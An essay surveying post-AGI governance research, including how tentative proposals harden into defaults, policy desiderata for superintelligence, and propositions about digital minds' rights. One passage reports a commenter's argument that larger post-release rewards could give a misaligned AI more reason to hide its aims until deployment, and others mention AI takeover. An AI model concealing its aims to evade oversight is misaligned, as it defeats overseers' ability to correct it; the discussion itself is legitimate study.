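# Mapping options or recommending designs in post-AGI governance research

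## What this research can produce, and how a draft becomes a default

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Post-AGI governance means the laws, institutions and norms that would order a world with AGI. Researchers in this field study, among other things, who may own resources in space, what protection AI systems should have, and how to stop a small group from using AI to seize a government. Few people work on these questions, most of which have no settled answer. Researchers also have not settled whether their work at this stage should produce questions, a comparison of possible arrangements, or a design for adoption.

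Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. In the essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "full" AGI only for a model that does almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert, at lower cost, and that learns from as few examples as the expert would need.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and, with it, technological change in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue from growth rates that one is likely. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running it about tenfold, so the amount of research AI can do could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. On their model, achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would require total research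 effort to rise roughly 600-fold over that decade, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total. These are extrapolations, and the trends could stop. If they continue, parliaments and treaty conferences would not speed up to match, and trial and error, the usual way societies get rid of bad rules, would be too slow.

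Digital minds are AI systems or emulated brains (working computer simulations of brains) that might have experiences or interests that matter morally. No agreed test shows which systems do.

### Five forms of output

Suppose a firm runs a digital mind on its servers and can duplicate it in an hour. It matters who is allowed to copy it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every running copy had a vote, most political power would go to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

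A researcher could respond with an open-problem list, which sets out questions and why they matter without answering them. The questions might include whether a copy needs the original's consent, who pays to keep it running, and whether a contract the original signed also binds the copy. The researcher could go further and propose criteria (some authors say "desiderata"), which are properties a good rule should have, without picking a rule. For instance, nobody should gain votes by making copies, and no copy should begin its existence in conditions it cannot leave.

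An option map compares several arrangements, with their assumptions, benefits and drawbacks, without recommending one. For example, a map could compare ways to decide whether a digital mind may be copied. The server's owner could decide, which is easy to administer but treats the mind as property. The mind itself could have to agree, but this assumes its agreement is meaningful, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that developers could train AI systems to express a preference for servitude. A public office could license each copy, which would cause delays and require a constant search for unlicensed copies.

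Next, the researcher might work out the licensing office in full, with a register, a deposit to cover a year of running costs, a cap of ten copies per mind and a court of appeal. This is a developed option, and its author need not be convinced of it. The detail is there because the drawbacks of a vague proposal are hard to see, so nobody can compare it fairly with a precise one. A blueprint is a concrete design that its author recommends for adoption, and here it could be the same twenty pages with a different preface.

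The two documents could therefore have identical clauses and differ only in the preface, where the author says how strongly he or she supports the design. An official who puts the deposit and the cap into a draft bill has no reason to include the preface. The more modest forms also have influence, because anyone who asks who may copy a digital mind already assumes that somebody may, and that minds come in countable units.

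### How a draft hardens

A default is the arrangement that applies, or the starting point that people use, when nobody makes a fresh choice. Hardening is the process by which a tentative idea becomes a default although nobody has re-examined it. It helps to divide the process into four steps:

1. A researcher states an idea with a hedge: "one possible cap, for illustration, is ten copies".
2. Others repeat it and drop the hedge: "the proposed cap of ten".
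3. People use it as the baseline for other work. An economist models a labour market with ten copies per mind, and anyone who prefers three or fifty has to explain the departure.
4. Changing course becomes costly, because contracts, software and careers now depend on the number.

This division is meant to help in reading the cases that follow, and is not an established theory. The evidence for it comes from studies of scientific claims, each of which covers only part of the sequence.

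Water research offers a well-documented example of the second and third steps. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traces two claims through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70 per cent of freshwater withdrawals. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the citation paths led to documents that had no supporting data or did not contain the number. The earliest primary source for the 40 per cent figure was an estimate of the share of grain, not of all crops, that would have to come from irrigated land in 2000. Later authors also turned "up to 40%" and "40–45%" into a plain 40. The developers of a land-surface model had built the 70 per cent figure into it as an input, and the World Bank had used it to argue that water would have to move from farms to industry and households.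 When the team recalculated the shares from the available data, it got 18 to 50 per cent for irrigated wheat and maize and 45 to 90 per cent for water. Both familiar numbers lie inside those ranges, so a claim that has become accepted without examination can still be roughly right.

Repetition can also add hedges as well as remove them. Puy and colleagues found that authors turned an uncertain claim into a firm one in 9 per cent of citation paths, and a firm claim into an uncertain one in about 8 per cent. Horn (2001) likewise observed, in *The Consequences of Citing Hedged Statements in Scientific Research Articles*, that scientists who paraphrase earlier conclusions often change the hedges, and so change the stated uncertainty. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025), an analysis of 13 million pairs of citing and cited sentences, found that a citation tends to be more faithful to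 the original when an intermediary paper had also cited that original faithfully. The first widely read summary of a tentative rule on copying minds may therefore matter nearly as much as the paper that proposed it.

The evidence for the fourth step is thinner. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* lists fundamentally flawed claims that have survived in academic writing for decades, such as the theory of "learning styles", and describes a bias towards favourable citation that works against their critics. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* gives a surgical example. In a network built from 51 follow-up studies of one lung operation, an article that questioned whether the operation worked had just two citations. The harm in these cases is to a reputation or an argument, but institutions can impose much heavier burdens. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that early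 decisions about protocols and liability law still shape the internet.

A proposal can be widely cited without becoming a default, since fifty authors may cite it in order to reject it. An idea can also become a default when its source is barely cited. In the irrigation literature, the oldest primary source for each figure had a single citation, but the figures themselves appeared in thousands of documents, and policy papers rarely gave any source. The better test is whether people start from the idea without giving a reason, and whether someone who wants a different starting point has to give one.

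Comparing an institution to a statistic is imperfect, because new data can correct a percentage while no measurement will show that a cap of ten copies is wrong. But a cap has opponents from the first day who have money at stake and will read the preface.

### What can wait for more capable AI

If early designs can become hard to change, one response is to leave the designing until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse present the argument for waiting before they criticise it. On this argument, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will either be misaligned with human aims and take over, so that the other problems no longer matter, or be aligned and able to solve them, so only alignment needs work today. They accept that some problems can wait. A chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand, for example, gains only the few years before AI does it better. They also see limited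 value in preparing now for nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping people's preferences, which will probably arrive late, though they would still like a few people to know the subject.

The argument fails when the problem arrives before the help does. A group could use AI of middling ability to seize a country or an AI company, and a later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power because the group would control it. Other problems arrive late, but the chance to deal with them comes early. States are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones they build later. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had gone effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. In other cases, delays mean that work has to start early, since treaties take years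 to negotiate, office-holders serve for years, and future decision-makers need time to learn the background.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. Suppose two countries are racing for superintelligence, and one has a 20 per cent chance of ending up with everything while the other has an 80 per cent chance. A treaty that guarantees them 20 and 80 per cent of the world's resources gives each the same expected share as the race, without the risk. Let u(s) be the value a country puts on a share s. If each addition to its share is worth less to it than the one before, then u(0.2) > 0.2·u(1) + 0.8·u(0), so the weaker country prefers the treaty. The stronger country does too, by the same reasoning. Once the race is over, the winner would have to give up resources by signing, so it has no self-interested reason to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making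 such promises credible would be very hard.

These reasons all support starting early, but they favor different kinds of output. An agreement between rivals, like the one just described, needs drafted terms rather than a list of questions. An official who needs years to learn a subject, however, may learn more from an option map than from a blueprint. If the first rule on copying minds is going to last sixty years, that is as much a reason to fear a poor draft as to have a good one ready. Sometimes the useful recommendation is a delay, such as an agreement to send no settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which leaves the eventual division open. Early work can also bring forward the date when AI can help. One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples is developing well-scoped questions, which is what an open-problem list contains.

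Their own advice on digital minds is mixed in the same way. They sketch candidate rights, such as the rights to hold property and make contracts, but deny that they want digital minds to have as many rights as possible. They think the most important work for now is research into which rights would be desirable and under what conditions.

### The worry about young fields

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In his essay, MacAskill urges the movement to take up AI rights, space governance, the preservation of democracy and other neglected subjects. His main caution is that few organisations or fellowships existed to take people in, so he expected a small number of people to do the groundwork while most pursued other careers and followed the field.

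In the replies to the essay, a commenter called cb raised a different problem. Because the fields are so new, and feedback and mentors so scarce, it seemed to cb much easier than in established AI safety work to have "zero or negative impact by shaping their early direction poorly". Another commenter, Wei Dai, feared that a movement built around these problems would produce people whose livelihoods and status depended on having solutions, real or perceived. That would make it harder to agree on a pause in AI development, which Wei Dai thinks some of the problems may require. This is the fourth step of hardening, occurring within a research community. Raymond D, who works on several of the topics, worried that a large influx of effective altruists could distort the discussion even if each one was reasonable, because many of them share the habits of judging actions by their consequences and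 thinking in terms of separate individuals. Research that only lists questions could cause this kind of harm as easily as research that proposes a design.

MacAskill replied that effective altruism should not be the only hub for this work, but that almost nobody else was doing it and some work was better than none. He compared the situation to the early days of AI alignment, when nearly all the research came from one small group.

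None of the three critics described a field that had gone wrong in this way, so the worry rests on the mechanism, which seems fairly plausible. Wei Dai credited a habit of self-doubt to early years in cryptography, where colleagues soon find the flaw in a scheme its inventor thought secure. But nobody can test a constitution for digital minds against a world that does not exist yet, so a poor first framing could go unnoticed for a long time.

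Someone writing about copying digital minds can go wrong in two ways. They may publish a flawed design, such as a cap that firms can evade by altering each copy slightly, and legislators may enact it before anyone spots the flaw. Or they may publish nothing definite while a bad default is already in force. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that digital people will by default have no legally protected rights, and that almost nobody has tried to think through what protection could look like. Firms would then copy digital people as they pleased, and the firms' practices could become entrenched without anyone having proposed them. Which error is worse depends on how bad the existing default is and how hard either outcome would be to undo. If whoever reaches a distant star system first can keep it, as may be the case, an unchallenged default could end in lock-in, a state that is very hard to reverse.

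## Criteria without a design: the "vector field" paper on superintelligence policy

An author who fears both a bad early design and an unchallenged default can publish criteria and leave the designing to others. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn did this in 2016 in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, as members of an AI governance programme at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Their revised version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), appeared in a book on the ethics of AI in 2020. In both versions, they assume without argument that superintelligence could arrive this century, do almost all human work and raise growth rates enormously. They ask what properties a good plan for governing the transition would have, and leave the plan itself to further work.

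### How the method works

People disagree about how much economic equality matters. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether the special circumstances of superintelligence, which they call Y, would give people of many ideologies reason to change their views in the same direction. They do not try to settle the disagreement or work out what each ideology implies separately. If X is the weight someone gives to equality today, f_Y(X) is the weight that person should give it under Y.

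Suppose, for illustration, that two ideologies weight equality at 0.2 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that machines do nearly all the work, so that most income goes to their owners, and that this gives both ideologies reason to add 0.1 to their weights. Then f_Y(X) = X + 0.1, and the weights become 0.3 and 0.8. The two sides disagree as much as before, but an adviser can advise both to care more about equality. The adviser can also tell a third party at 0.4 to move to 0.5. The shifts could differ in size and still be useful. For example, under f_Y(X) = X + 0.2(1 − X), the first two weights rise to 0.36 and 0.76.

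Now suppose the first ideology's weight on equality rises from 0.2 to 0.5, because its adherents value equality only as a protection against unrest and expect more unrest. The second's falls from 0.7 to 0.4, because its adherents objected to inequality mainly as a cause of poverty, and poverty has ended. An adviser can record both changes but cannot work out how someone with a weight of 0.4 should adjust it, since two people could hold that weight for different reasons and move in opposite directions. Bostrom and colleagues write that f would then be "nothing more than a lookup table". Analysts would have to go back to defending one standard or examining each separately.

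In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are ideologies and the arrows are the shifts. The authors describe the comparison as metaphorical, and they mostly give the direction of a shift but not its size.

The "vector field" paper lists a shift only if it is still desirable in its general form, a condition it calls a universalizability criterion. Suppose superintelligence gave country A more reason to harm country B, and B more reason to harm A. The common pattern would be "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", which the criterion excludes because nobody would want everyone to follow that rule. This keeps the list from becoming a guide to winning the race. The criterion is also a small value judgement, and a government that is sure of winning might not accept it.

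### The twelve criteria

The revised paper has twelve criteria under four headings. The first heading, efficiency, concerns how much there is to share. "Expeditious progress" matters more because the possible gains are so large, and because people alive today might miss them, including much longer lives, if progress is slow. AI safety matters more because the risk of extinction may not be very small. "Conditional stabilization" means that if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination, somebody takes drastic measures in time. Such a failure could come from a race in which developers neglect safety, or from a weapon that could destroy humanity and is cheap to build once invented. "Non-turbulence" matters more because institutions that take years to agree on a rule would face rapid change, and could either rush through bad regulation or fall behind.

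The allocation criteria concern who gets what. The argument for "universal benefit" uses the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share the gains. Under "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the mathematician's symbol for a tiny quantity, values that take few resources to satisfy, and meet little objection apart from the resources they use, should receive at least a very small share of a very large economy. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 per cent of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings. Whether a rich state gave 0.1 or 10 per cent would then matter much less than whether it gave anything at all.

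The third allocation criterion, continuity, would limit two kinds of upheaval. In "concentration", wealth and power become more unequal. In "permutation", people's future rank depends less on their present rank. Continuity would also preserve the stability that people need to strike bargains before they know who will win, like the treaty between rivals described earlier. The authors apply the same reasoning to power. They think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

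The "vector field" paper sets two criteria for population. The first is that sentient digital minds should not suffer mistreatment, which the paper calls "mind crime". This matters more because such minds could be numerous, cheap to create and unable to show distress in ways people recognise. The second is a coordinated policy on creating new beings. States now support children whose parents cannot, and this would quickly become unaffordable if parents could make any number of digital children. Votes for copies are another problem, which also worries MacAskill and Moorhouse. Here the paper begins to map options, giving a democracy three choices. It could deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let political power go to whoever can pay for copies. A footnote describes a version of the first option in which a new mind receives a share of its creator's vote,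 so that each "clan" keeps the same total.

The last heading, process, covers how decisions are made. Its criteria are wisdom and technical understanding, the capacity to act fast (or to slow AI down enough for institutions to cope), and rules that can adapt. Rules on consent, for example, might need to change. If an AI system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, a signature would no longer be evidence that a deal was fair, and the law might have to require that the signatory had an AI adviser too.

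### Too general or not neutral

Bostrom and colleagues aim to be "somewhat neutral" between common ideologies and interests. Much of that neutrality comes from conditional wording. The argument for universal benefit, for example, applies to an actor to the extent that the actor accepts norms of fairness. This avoids telling anyone what to value, but it also means the argument gives no reason to change course to those who place no weight on fairness, the people most likely to ignore the girl in Azerbaijan.

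Other criteria take sides more openly. Expeditious progress includes policies that lead "with high probability to the eventual development of safe superintelligence", so anyone who wants humanity never to build it would have to reject this criterion. Continuity favours people who are already well placed. The paper concedes in a footnote that if everyone swapped positions at random, the poor would gain on average at the expense of elites. It replies that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, not a few poor people changing places with the rich. That seems right about egalitarians, but a poor country acting in its own interest would still have reason to welcome a reshuffle.

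Of the criteria, conditional stabilization involves the heaviest commitment. The paper suggests improving existing global institutions, but also says that the world might prefer paths that "empower some actor with a decisive strategic advantage", to be used if necessary. The criterion mentions a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top), intensive global surveillance and the suppression of dangerous knowledge as possible means. These measures are meant only for a looming catastrophe, but somebody would have to build the capacity to take them in advance.

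According to some theories of freedom, such as the political philosopher Philip Pettit's, people are unfree if anyone has an unchecked capacity to interfere with them, even if that person is benevolent and never uses it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026), a paper on whether a superintelligence could hold legitimate authority, draws on Pettit's theory. Someone who accepts this theory could conclude that superintelligence makes a single dominant actor more dangerous, while someone chiefly worried about extinction concludes that the world needs one. Their arrows point in opposite directions, as in the lookup-table case. A defender of the criterion could answer that Pettit's followers would also choose domination over extinction. But in practice nobody would know for certain that extinction was the alternative, and the criterion does not specify how likely extinction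 must be or who decides.

General criteria might avoid the dispute, but they give less guidance. For example, one plan might give a single international project a monopoly on superintelligence, while a rival plan might license a dozen firms that share their profits with everyone. The monopoly does better on conditional stabilization, because one body could order a halt, but the licensing plan does better at preventing concentration. Both could provide universal benefit. The paper gives more weight to stabilization and continuity but does not say how much more, so readers have to choose between the plans using their own weights and probabilities. A sharper criterion, such as "one body must be able to stop all training within a week", would favour the monopoly and lose the support of everyone who fears that body.

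The objection is that a criterion everyone can accept is too general to guide a choice, and making it specific enough to do so would end its neutrality. This is a serious objection to the list, but it doesn't apply to every item. The criteria are more useful for identifying bad or incomplete plans than for choosing between decent ones. For example, a plan under which one firm keeps all the gains fails the universal benefit criterion on almost any view of fairness, and a plan with no provision for digital minds is obviously incomplete.

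### How readers and later authors used the list

One reader spent six to eight hours on a LessWrong post, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, and was "not quite sure what the epistemic state of the paper is", or even what its goal was. Bostrom and colleagues had said repeatedly that their list of criteria was incomplete, but the reader could not tell what share of the important criteria they thought they had found, or why it was worth listing them at this stage. The reader's best guess was that Bostrom was setting up a policy group and had written down the implications of his earlier book, *Superintelligence*, as an obvious starting point.

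None of this made the reader hostile. The paper seemed reasonable and careful, and partly because of Bostrom's record, the reader felt safe adopting its framings without spending another 30 to 100 hours examining them. Busy people have to rely on this kind of trust, but it also makes it easier for a tentative list to become treated as settled. The notes also contain mistakes. They give 0.00001 per cent of world output as a share that might be enough to provide the $40,000 income. The paper's figure is 5 per cent, so the notes assume an economy 500,000 times larger. They also summarise continuity as a wish to sustain the existing distribution of wealth and power, whereas the paper called only for "a reasonable degree of continuity" and linked it to the reader's own dislike of upheaval.

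In the notes, the reader took the lookup-table passage to mean only that facts matter separately from values, and was amused that anyone needed to write it. A commenter on the notes replied that the method also needs facts to matter to different people in a shared way. If one person thinks mostly about individual consumption and another about dignity and relationships, the same fact may affect their views quite differently. The commenter is right, and the point applies especially to equality, because people value it for such different reasons. The reader also noted that the allocation and process criteria would fit any technological revolution. That makes them less distinctive, but researchers could at least check them against the industrial revolution.

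Two of the three authors, Flynn and Dafoe, soon co-wrote a concrete proposal. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms commit in advance to donating part of any extraordinarily large profits. A longer report of the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) quotes the 2018 paper's passage on turbulence to explain why such a buffer would help, but it judges the design by six new criteria, such as transparency, adequacy and keeping signatories competitive with firms that have not signed.

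These narrower criteria did help produce a design. Firms would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. A firm whose profits equalled 2 per cent of world product would give away about a tenth of them. The brackets are the same in both texts, but the wording became more tentative. In 2019 the team was "preliminarily proposing" the formula, while in 2020 it called the formula an illustration and a baseline for others to build on, not a firm proposal. The new wording makes it clearer that the formula was by then a developed option, although calling it a "baseline" invites the third step of hardening.

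The original list would have been a useful supplement. The clause does well on universal benefit and could reduce turbulence, but has little to do with stabilization or the treatment of digital minds. None of the twelve criteria could be used to decide whether the third bracket should be 20 or 30 per cent.

Other authors have used the paper's diagnosis more than its list of criteria. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, takes turbulence as the problem and looks to contract and treaty law for solutions. He mainly proposes that parties agree now to be bound by some decisions made later, when more is known, within limits they set in advance. They could do this through arbitration or renegotiation clauses, for example. The approach also suits people worried about lock-in, because it allows a concrete agreement without fixing every term.

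Rost calls the vector field paper the closest work to his own inquiry, but finds that it sets no necessary conditions and does not classify failures. He therefore builds a test with six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether people can correct the system or shut it down), non-domination, limits on scope, and resilience. A proposal that fails on any one of them is inadequate. He applies the test to a superintelligence with limited governing powers and finds structural failures on four dimensions. He thinks better institutions could fix two of these failures, but the other two need new political theory. Because it sets minimum requirements, his test is much more decisive than a list of directions, but it also commits him to the values behind each dimension.

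Bostrom later assessed a worked-out model, open global investment, against a set of governance criteria, and MacAskill has proposed criteria for viatopia, his term for an intermediate society on track for a near-best future. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents an AI-assisted tool that scores policies on several dimensions. The paper examines whether value-neutral policy analysis is possible, and documents the choices behind the tool's scoring so that users can compare them with their own priorities. None of these works scores a proposal on the twelve criteria.

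*My favourite version of an international AGI project* goes further by ranking its criteria in approximate order of importance and then offering a best-guess design that draws on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The author thinks most of the gains come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The author is not confident in every part of the design, but because the ranking is explicit, readers who think a monopoly is the greater danger can see exactly where they disagree.

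## Tentative propositions and question lists about digital minds

Only two of the twelve criteria in the "vector field" paper were about digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), first drafted in 2020, covers the subject in far more detail. It is a bulleted list of well over a hundred claims about consciousness, the interests of AI systems, security, democracy and the division of resources. The entries include criteria, options and recommendations to AI companies, one with a suggested budget.

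Bostrom and Shulman write in the introduction that they put the propositions forward "very tentatively", to invite discussion, and are "not ready, at this point, to confidently or 'officially' endorse them". They end by repeating that they do not mean to lay down dogmas. Yet they state most of the propositions without hedging. The first is "The substrate-independence thesis is true". This thesis holds that a conscious mind could run on silicon as well as on brain tissue if the computation were right. Many later propositions use "must" or "should" where a reader of the introduction would expect "might".

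Other entries have their own hedges, such as one that says it is "not obvious" whether current or near-future AI systems have any consciousness. This makes the unhedged entries harder to interpret, because the authors may feel sure of them or may be relying on the general disclaimer. Anyone who quotes a single entry also omits that disclaimer, just as an official can copy a clause from a blueprint without its preface.

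Bostrom and Shulman wanted some of these ideas to last. They expected political interest in digital minds to grow quickly after a dramatic breakthrough, and thought the theories current by then could shape what people did. They also recommended a pilot project in a real AI system, even one with "questionable philosophical grounding", to establish a precedent. Elsewhere in the list, they warned against making too many specific, permanent choices early. The two positions are compatible if the precedent is easy to abandon, but precedents are useful partly because people are reluctant to drop them.

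### Three of the propositions

Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings have the same moral status, meaning that they matter equally for their own sake, if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, even if they are made of different materials. This is the principle of substrate non-discrimination. A parallel principle covers beings that differ only in how they came to exist.

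These conditions are demanding. Someone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious could accept the principle and conclude that it never applies to a computer. The principle also would not settle anything about today's AI systems, because they do not function like people. The paper also lists possible exceptions. On one theory, a being's relationships can raise its moral status, as they may for babies and pets. Equal status also need not mean equal treatment, since parents can owe more to their own children than to other children who matter just as much. The principle is therefore much weaker than the claim that AI systems deserve the same rights as people.

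The proposition on mass copying is more forceful. Once someone can mass-produce digital minds loyal to a chosen cause, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". Suppose a party in a country with ten million human voters owns one loyal digital mind that can vote. If the number of copies doubles every day and the party can pay for the servers, the copies outnumber the human voters on the 24th day, whereas a human baby takes about 18 years to become a voter.

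The "vector field" paper had given democracies a third choice, letting political power go to whoever could pay for copies. Bostrom and Shulman rule this out by writing "must", but give no reason. Most readers would probably agree with them, but the shorter wording hides that this is a value judgement. The proposition also limits the principle about origins. Bostrom and Shulman accept that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, because equal votes would reward whoever made the copies.

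The third proposition is that AI companies should store enough information about their most advanced systems to reconstruct them later. Ideally, they would save the full state of every copy at each step of its operation, but Bostrom and Shulman think this would probably cost too much. They would prefer that companies at least keep each copy's full state when it stops. If even that is too expensive, companies could keep the trained model, its training data, the random numbers used and the users' keystrokes, so that someone could rebuild the same state. Failing that, companies should keep as much as they can. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may be reasonable to spend "perhaps on the order of 0.1%" of a system's budget on storage, or $100,000 for a system that costs $100 million to run.

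Storage would let people put safety first without giving up on fairness. A company might have to restrict or shut down an early system that could be dangerous. If the system turned out to have interests that mattered, a later and safer society could revive and compensate it. This proposition keeps more options open than the other two, because a company cannot recover a model it has deleted. It still has drawbacks that the authors don't discuss. A permanent record of users' keystrokes would conflict with any promise to delete their conversations. The 0.1 per cent figure is hedged three times, but a round number like that can still become a standard.

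### Rights for minds whose wishes people choose

Zack Davis, a sympathetic critic, found the list "too conservative, too anthropomorphic". Bostrom and Shulman write that freedom of speech and other rights would need "adaptation" for AI systems with superhuman abilities, which Davis thought a substantial understatement. People developed ideas such as consent and exploitation for creatures that already had needs of their own from evolution, and that suffer under a tyrant because of those needs. The makers of an AI system choose what it will want. In Davis's view, this makes them less like a king who must respect his subjects' rights than like the environment in which a species evolved.

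To illustrate the difference, Davis imagined a political campaign that trains AI systems to argue with voters on social media. The candidate loses, but the systems keep posting. Silencing them could be far worse than silencing a person, though it may seem like the same question of free speech, because a mind shaped by a billion rounds of training on political advertising might feel about posting as people feel about breathing. The problem is that the systems willingly do work that people no longer want done.

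Davis was also puzzled by the suggestion that society might owe compensation to successfully aligned AI systems. If a system wants exactly what its owners want, it has nothing of its own to spend the money on. This objection holds only for a very strict sense of "aligned", because a cooperative system with a few wishes of its own could use the payment.

The list already includes part of Davis's objection. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an AI system's informed consent may not protect it if its designers engineered the consent, and they oppose making minds that would probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist. Davis is still right about the vocabulary, because an official who reads that a right needs "adaptation" will start from the human right and look for exceptions. The harder decision is what the system should want, and it comes before any question of rights.

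Bostrom replied in the comments that the paper was "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". He and his co-author had got stuck and published a working outline, which was "not really optimized for anybody, unfortunately". He said the propositions were all meant to be true, and that the wider structure could serve as scaffolding that might "slightly constrain and inform people's thinking". He suspected that analogies with familiar things worked poorly here, but thought deduction from first principles might go wrong just as often.

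The reply explains the uneven tone better than the published introduction does. Readers who know that the list was the outline of a book will expect many entries to lack arguments. But the reply is in a comment thread, which people who download the paper won't see. Scaffolding is also a fair description of the third step of hardening, in which people begin to build on an idea without re-examining it.

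The discussion also gave Bostrom and Shulman some of the feedback they had asked for. They had suggested that a system could receive more reward in use than its training had led it to expect, much as modern comforts exceed what evolution prepared people for. A commenter warned that this could give a misaligned system more reason to hide its aims until release. Suppose the system will be released in b time steps, can earn at most M per step from then on, and values a reward one step later at a fraction d of the same reward now. Its total reward from release is then worth at most M·d^b/(1 − d) to it now, and raising M makes hiding its aims more worthwhile. Others replied that the effect was probably small, and that the reward people intend may not be the reward the system expects. Writing a book-length argument for the suggestion might have revealed this problem before publication, but publishing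 the bare outline revealed it too.

### What became of the hedges

Later work has kept the claim about copying conditional. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in the companion paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, asked how to treat digital minds that might have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. In the published version, they wrote that explosive reproduction "could allow digital minds to vastly outnumber humans in a relatively short time". Mogensen, Saad and Butlin (2024), in *Digital Minds*, quoted this passage in full, including the "could", and added that a population explosion might follow if there were commercial reasons to build conscious systems and nothing held it back. MacAskill and Moorhouse later kept the point about votes conditional too, describing what would happen if every copy had a vote.

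Specialists therefore kept the hedge. The firmest wording of the idea is Bostrom and Shulman's own, in a sentence of the *Propositions* that begins with "when" and later uses "must". The wording may be firmer there because the bulleted list, unlike the companion paper, had no room for an argument. Mogensen and colleagues took the passage from the companion paper, so this sequence does not show that the *Propositions* influenced the later authors.

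Summaries written for a wider public were less careful. According to the abstract in an online bibliography's entry for *Propositions concerning digital minds and society* (2020), Bostrom and Shulman expect AI systems to match many animals in moral status "soon". In the 2023 text, they write only that AI systems are likely to reach the moral status of animals before that of humans, and they give no date. The abstract may describe an earlier draft, but anyone who relies on it will think the 2023 text predicts that this will happen soon.

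*Overreading the Future* (2024), a post on an Emory University blog, gives one non-specialist's reaction to the list. The writer describes it as part of current attempts to prepare for a society after AGI, and wonders whether some of its points will "become relevant and be implemented in the next decade" or only in fifty years. Some of the ideas seemed to the writer about ten years overdue. The claims were offered for discussion, but the writer was already asking when they would be implemented. One blog post is limited evidence of whether readers notice hedges, and experiments are a better guide. AI companies have since adopted welfare policies, some of which resemble entries in the list, but this doesn't show that the policies came from it.

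### Questions without answers

Mogensen and colleagues, three philosophers, mostly avoided the problem by publishing questions. They ask how to test AI systems for consciousness, how to recognise pleasure and pain in something without a nervous system, whether consciousness needs biology, which mental traits give a being moral standing, and what rules should govern the creation of systems that might be conscious. They also say that they disagree with one another about which theories of consciousness are plausible.

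One of their questions is very close to Davis's objection. Many people feel that it would be wrong to create a digital mind that is perfectly happy to serve, but they note that it is hard to explain why. Bostrom and Shulman's rule for a similar case is that an AI system capable of informed consent should work only if it gives that consent. Someone designing a happy servant can fully comply with this rule. The question is more useful here because it directs attention to the unsolved problem of explaining what, if anything, would be wrong with creating such a mind.

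The question list is not neutral, though. The authors define digital minds as conscious, which Bostrom and Shulman do not, and they think people will probably treat at least some of them as mere tools. They also take up the practical suggestion that developers who are unsure which of several features indicate consciousness could build systems with all of them or none. They say their choice of topics reflects their training in the philosophy of mind and ethics, which may be why none of the topics is about property, contracts or votes. Legal personhood comes up only in a survey of US adults, about a third of whom accepted or leaned towards the view that sentient AI systems should be legal persons.

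In *Gideon Futerman's Quick takes*, from March 2025, Futerman (2025) wanted researchers to spend less effort on whether systems like today's could be sentient. Futerman wanted them to ask instead which forms of post-AGI governance would turn out well if most of the beings that matter morally were digital, which of those forms would require action before superintelligence arrives, and how anyone could make progress under present political conditions. On the last question, Futerman warned that research alone would not be enough.

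Ryan Greenblatt objected that the first question seemed to assume that much of the moral value of the future would lie in AI workers. Greenblatt expected most of it to lie in beings that people create for the sake of the beings' own lives. If Greenblatt is right, rules about wages and consent matter less than rules about which minds people may create. Futerman thought most of the value could lie in either group, depending partly on what kind of lock-in occurs. Bradford Saad, who co-wrote the 2024 list, agreed that such work was needed and invited applications to a part-time fellowship where Saad hoped to lead a project on it. These replies came within four days, but the questions had not yet produced any scenarios.

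MacAskill and Moorhouse also want researchers to study which rights would be desirable before anyone grants many of them. This order makes sense if legislators are willing to wait for the answers.

### A design for private-law rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein propose, for the sake of human safety, that AGI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already do. They use "AGI" for capable systems that can pursue long-term goals, conscious or not, so their proposal doesn't have to wait for the problem of consciousness to be solved.

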